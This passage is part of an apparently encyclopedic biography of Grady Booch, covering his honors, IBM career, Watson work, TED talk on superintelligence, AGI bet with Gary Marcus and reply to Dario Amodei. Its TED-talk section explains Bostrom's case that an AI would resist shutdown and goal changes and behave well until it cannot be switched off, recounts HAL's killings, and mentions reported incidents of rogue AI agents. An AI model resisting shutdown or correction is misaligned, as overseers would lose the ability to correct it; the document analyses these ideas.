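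His largest historical project is *Computing: The Human Experience*, a documentary he describes as a version of Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* about computing and what it means to be human. One of its themes is how much of modern computing came from the Second World War and the Cold War. He likes to say that computing was "woven on a loom of sorrow". His own early career on military systems is a small part of that history.

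Booch was developing the documentary for public broadcast around the time of his 2016 award. Rock the JVM's *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing* (2025) lists it as ongoing work, and in February 2026 he said he was still "trying to do this documentary". He gave no release date.

### Honors

Most biographies of Booch mention five honors from professional societies. Each row gives what the honor is generally for, except the last, which gives the reason from Booch's own citation.

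| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | ACM Fellow | Association for Computing Machinery | Outstanding accomplishments in computing |
| 2007 | Turing Lecture | British Computer Society (BCS) and Institution of Engineering and Technology | An invited annual lecture; Booch spoke on the promise, limits and beauty of software |
| 2010 | IEEE Fellow | IEEE, the engineering society | An extraordinary record of accomplishments in its fields |
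| 2012 | Lovelace Medal | BCS | Contributions to the understanding or advancement of computing |
| 2016 | Computer Pioneer Award | IEEE Computer Society | "Pioneering work in Object Modeling" that led to UML |

The Computer Pioneer Award is for work done at least 15 years earlier. The IEEE Computer Society's announcement, *IBM's Grady Booch Receives the 2016 IEEE-CS Computer Pioneer Award* (2016), repeats the claim that Booch originated both the term and the practice of object-oriented design, but that claim is not in the award citation.

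### Whether he is still at IBM

Sources disagree about Booch's current position. One online biography says he worked at IBM Research until December 2025, and a profile on the news site TeamDay calls him an "IBM Fellow Emeritus", a title for retired Fellows. But The Pragmatic Engineer introduced him in February 2026 as IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, and so did the conference Nerdearla in its announcement of a talk.

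His own website also still gives the IBM title, but that is not strong evidence that he still holds it. The biography in Booch's *Handbook of Software Architecture* says he was "recently" named a Computer Pioneer, which happened in 2016, so he has evidently not revised all of it for years. Podcast hosts and conference organizers often copy such biographies. On Oxide and Friends in February 2026, Booch said he had been "very happy in research the last several years", which either a current employee or a recent retiree could say.

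Booch probably retired from IBM around the end of 2025. Reports of his departure are specific and consistent, and the sources that still use his old title may be based on an out-of-date biography. But neither he nor IBM appears to have announced his retirement, so the date is unconfirmed.

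## How Booch came to comment on AI

Booch was interested in AI long before it was part of his job. In a 2007 interview, he told Runciman, a writer for the British Computer Society, that a *Life* magazine article had made him want to work with computers. It was about Shakey, an early mobile robot, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Booch remembered being 10 or 11 at the time, but *Life* ran the article in November 1970, when he was 15 and had already built his first computer. The reporter quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Booch later became a regular critic of such predictions.

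### Watson and embodied cognition

In *On the Ontological Nature of Software-Intensive Systems*, an IBM research report, Booch (2010) warned against comparing the brain to a computer too casually. He wrote that it would be like studying the New York Stock Exchange by attaching probes to a few of its circuits, which would reveal little about economics. Still, he argued that if the brain is computable, meaning that a program could in principle do what it does, someone could in theory build one in software. He returned to the subject in a 2013 lecture at the Computer History Museum. According to SIGCIS's *CHM lecture*, he said that sentient machines were inevitable, disagreeing with the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that no computer can simulate conscious thinking.

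By then IBM had its own famous AI system, Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. For each clue, Watson generated many possible answers, used a large number of separate programs to score them against evidence, and combined the scores into a confidence level. It did not buzz if the confidence was too low. Getting so many parts to work together was a problem of software architecture, and Booch wrote about it that July in his magazine column, *The Soul of a New Watson* (2011).

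IBM put more than $1 billion into its Watson group (Robohub, *#RoboBusiness Day 1*, 2015) and marketed the technology as "cognitive computing". Booch led the work on cognitive systems for the company's Global Technology Outlook, a forecast of technical trends. By April 2016 he was also chief scientist of a project called Watson/M, according to Taft.

Watson/M focused on embodied cognition, IBM's term for AI that senses and acts through a physical body or place. In a 2016 eWEEK interview, *IBM Aims Watson at Embodied Cognition*, Booch talked about putting Watson into robots, on-screen characters and the walls of operating rooms. IBM and SoftBank (2016) had already announced a version of Watson for the Pepper robot. Booch admitted that such work was outside IBM's "wheelhouse".

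He explained the idea in *What is the Self?* (2017), a webinar for systems engineers. Suppose a visitor asks the way to the elevator, and the other person only nods toward it. To understand the nod, a machine has to see the person, know where both of them are standing and connect the gesture with the question. "Embodiment is a requirement for true intelligence," Booch said, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *IBM Watson's Chief Scientist Shares Glimpse of the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He also wanted such machines to have an identity, which he conceded was a little controversial.

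One of his design problems came from NASA's plans for Mars. He had met NASA's robot builders through IBM, whose *Live Blogging from the Cognitive Colloquium* lists him on a panel with the leader of the agency's Robonaut project. A radio signal takes about 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, so an astronaut who asks Houston for help would wait at least 26 minutes on average for an answer. Booch described a solution that put mission control inside the Orion spacecraft, as a system that monitors the equipment, predicts failures and acts before they happen. Humanoid robots would land before the astronauts, build facilities and later join the science team.

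Booch said he needed to build "something very much like a HAL but without the homicidal tendencies". HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew. Booch saw this as mainly a hard engineering problem that included some AI, and therefore as a job for a systems engineer.

### Self

Booch has also experimented with a cognitive architecture he calls Self, a design for how perception, memory, reasoning and action fit together in one artificial mind. It combines Minsky's "society of mind", the "subsumption architecture" of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the "strange loops" of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

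Minsky thought a mind consists of many small agents, none intelligent alone. *Examining the Society of Mind* explains that he did not look for one basic principle behind all thought. In the robot, one agent might recognize tools, another plan routes and a third track the battery, and intelligence would come from how they work together. Booch had long designed software in a similar way, out of objects that each do a limited job.

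Brooks's idea would keep the robot safe while it plans. He built control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer steers the robot around obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a higher one sends it toward places worth exploring. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, so the robot still steers around rocks if the route planner crashes.

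The idea of a sense of self comes from Hofstadter's strange loop, in which a mind's picture of the world includes a picture of itself. That picture affects what the mind does next, and what it does changes the picture. A robot that has dropped three tools could record that its grip is unreliable, ask for help with delicate work, and update the record after a repair.

The three ideas are hard to combine because Brooks wanted robots to manage without a central model of the world, while Hofstadter's loop needs a model, at least of the self. Booch does not claim to have solved the problem. He said on Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026) that he had spent the last six years working with neuroscientists to understand the architecture of the brain.

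### "Don't fear superintelligent AI"

Booch's most widely seen statement on AI is probably his TED talk, which has had more than 2.8 million views. TED released it on February 17, 2017, and Complexity Digest (2017) listed it the same day. He gave it at TED@IBM, probably in late 2016, since he mentions in it the television series *Westworld*, which began that October. He later placed the talk around 2014 and said he gave it out of annoyance with a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014.

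In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch summarizes Bostrom as saying that AI systems will develop an "insatiable thirst for information", learn how to learn, and eventually discover that they have goals contrary to human needs. Bostrom, however, worries mainly about the goals people give a machine at the start. He argues that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to keep running, gain resources and stop people from changing the goal. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to resist being shut down and to use materials that people need, even if it hated no one. If it were far more capable than its rivals, people might have no second chance to correct it.

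Booch's first reason for calm is that people teach such systems instead of programming them, and so pass on human values. He says an AI legal assistant trained on the law also absorbs the mercy and justice in it. Training conveys much that nobody writes down as rules, but a system can learn what people value without adopting it as a goal, much as a con artist can understand honesty. Booch also says he would trust such an AI as much as a well-trained human, or more. That is hard to reconcile with his comment in the webinar that understanding and debugging a system that learns is "a pretty gnarly problem".

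He is not afraid of lone attackers either, because training a powerful system takes more resources than one person has. That is still true of training the most powerful models, but copying a trained model takes far fewer resources, and several companies now publish models that anyone can download.

Booch says that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He argues that HAL was dangerous only because it controlled the whole ship, and that nobody is building an AI that controls the weather or the tides. This is a good answer to the films, since knowledge alone has no physical effect. Bostrom replies that a system with enough skill at persuasion, hacking or business could gain control that nobody gave it. People may also hand over control because it is useful. Booch's own Mars design does this by giving the AI mission control and letting it act on its predictions.

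Booch adds that a superintelligence would have to compete with people for resources. Bostrom would agree, and that competition is part of what worries him.

Near the end, Booch says, "We can always unplug them." He had been more careful in 2010, when he wrote that he held the power of life and death over a software system "as long as I have my hand on the power switch". Bostrom doubts that people would keep control of the switch. A system that expects people to switch it off for misbehaving has a reason to behave well until they can no longer switch it off. *2001* is also an awkward example for Booch, because by the time an astronaut disconnects HAL, it has learned of the plan by reading the crew's lips and killed everyone else.

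Two months after TED released Booch's talk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave one on the same problem. Russell (2017) proposed building robots that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2 points (6 minus 4). If the owner knows which is true and can stop a bad action, the expected value is 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that its own judgment is right. Russell treats a working off switch, which Booch takes for granted, as something engineers have to design for.

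Finally, Booch calls worrying now about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from problems such as how to organize society when it needs less human labor. Those problems did deserve attention, but people can work on both. If making AI safe takes decades, the work needs to start well before the danger arrives. Whether worrying now is a distraction depends heavily on how far off superintelligence is, and Booch gave no estimate in the talk.

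### "A few generations"

Booch gave one for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a written exchange with Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The exchange probably dates from January 2023, because Marcus mentions CNET's error-filled AI-produced articles, which were then in the news.

Booch and Marcus agreed on most things, including that the mind was computable, that language models were nowhere near AGI, and that making them bigger would not be enough. But Marcus thought AGI would quite possibly arrive before 2100, while Booch thought it was "more like a few generations" away. Booch said that, as a historian of computing, he had a "jaded and cynical view" of his field's optimism. Researchers had expected to reach machine intelligence first through formal logic, then through knowledge engineering. He thought terms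 like "AGI" and "the singularity" were often best for selling books and writing clickbait.

Booch expected great progress within decades on the parts of a mind, such as reasoning, learning and memory. But he argued that nobody knew how to assemble them, which he called "a problem of architecture." He pointed out that scientists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and still have not built armies of artificial worms. He noted that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to people.

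The evolutionary comparison is weak, because evolution was not trying to build a mind and engineers can work far faster. The argument about integration is stronger, and Marcus agreed that it was a "huge huge unsolved problem". But Booch assumes that someone has to design the whole system. Training can also produce working combinations of skills that no one planned, as when one language model learns both to translate and to write programs.

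Marcus replied that a field can move quickly once researchers find the right idea. Biologists identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944 and could copy it at will by 1983. If AGI needed seven more discoveries, he said, and they came once a decade, he would still win the bet. Counting from 2023, the seventh would come in 2093 at that rate, but in 2128 at one every fifteen years, so the result depends on a rate that neither man could know. Discoveries can also overlap, which helps Marcus, but combining them could take longer than finding them, which helps Booch.

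Booch and Marcus bet a pizza on their argument, which was partly about definitions. Marcus defined AGI as intelligence with the flexibility and reliability of a human's, and did not require sentience. Booch preferred to talk about a spectrum from intelligence through consciousness to sentience and "sapience". Even so, he wanted to see an AI apply skills from video games to a shipyard crane, a New York street or an unfamiliar kitchen.

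Booch said he would be delighted to be wrong, but also frightened. He thought governments could not deal wisely with the ethical questions if a synthetic intelligence appeared within a single generation. People might treat the new minds as slaves, and the giant company that owned them might leave individuals with little power. He also had doubts about teaching AI good values, and asked Marcus, "whose values?" These worries weaken his claim that the subject is a distraction, but they do not contradict the TED talk outright, because they are about how people would respond, not about a hostile machine.

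### The reply to Dario Amodei

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing all code within a year (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). At Davos on January 20, 2026, he went further, saying that AI models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months (Turkovic, 2026). Two weeks later, the host of The Pragmatic Engineer gave Booch a less hedged version, that software engineering would be "automatable in 12 months", and Booch called it "utter bullshit".

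Booch uses AI tools himself, and Anthropic's Claude is his "go to system" for programming. When he wanted to draw a network diagram with a JavaScript library he had never used, he asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, for the simplest possible version with five nodes, studied the code, and then asked for changes. On Oxide and Friends, he compared a language model to an energetic intern who won't stop talking, and said he checks its work before it goes near his production code.

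Booch mainly objects that writing code is only one part of software engineering. Engineers also have to balance cost, law, ethics and technical limits, and he says none of the automation Amodei describes deals with those decisions. He compares AI coding tools to the first compilers, which translated languages such as Fortran into machine instructions. In the 1950s, some programmers feared that compilers would destroy their work. Compilers did replace much of it, but the profession grew from thousands of people to millions. Booch expects AI to lead to more software too, much of it written by amateurs for their own use. He also expects job losses among the people who run the systems that test and release software, and says they will need to learn new skills.

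The comparison works better for demand than for what the tools do. For the greenhouse controller in Booch's textbook, a compiler translates the instruction to turn on the heater below 65 degrees but does not choose the number. If a grower asks an AI tool to keep the tomatoes warm without wasting power, the tool may have to make design decisions itself, choosing the temperatures, the gap between them and what to do if a sensor fails.

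Booch answers the complaint that English is too vague for programming by saying that engineers already describe what they want to a colleague in English, and the colleague turns it into code. But that colleague is a software engineer, and the AI tool is doing that person's job.

Booch also says that the tools work only on problems people have solved hundreds of times, and that Amodei has a company to promote. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about his forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Booch has an interest too, because he is defending his own profession.

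On Oxide and Friends that same week, Booch said language models were "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", by which he meant producing theories from data. He said a model trained on mid-1800s science would never have discovered cells or viruses. Biologists already knew about cells by then, so half the example fails. The general claim is probably wrong too. Inferring a bug's cause from its symptoms is a small act of abduction, and AI coding tools do it routinely.

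In the same conversation he said he was not worried about superintelligence but feared that billionaires would use AI to make themselves more powerful. He has kept writing about AI since. On October 20, Leanpub (2026) launched Shweta Vohra's *Dear Software & AI Architect*, with a foreword by Booch.

### His views and AI in late 2026

By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. That supports Amodei on coding and counts against Booch's view that the tools handle only familiar problems, since some of that code is for new research. It does not settle whether AI can take over the rest of software engineering, and Amodei's twelve months run until January 2027. Booch's estimate for AGI looks much too long by current forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human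 AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which is still only 17 years after Booch's exchange with Marcus. These forecasts could be wrong, and neither is about sentience, but both describe something close to the early arrival that Booch said would frighten him.

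A different problem with the TED talk is that teaching a system does not reliably give it the values its makers intended, and that a system can cause trouble without commanding the whole world. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The cases don't settle whether a superintelligence would seek power or whether people could unplug one. They also have little bearing on Booch's worry about billionaires, which applies even to an AI that does exactly what its owner wants.
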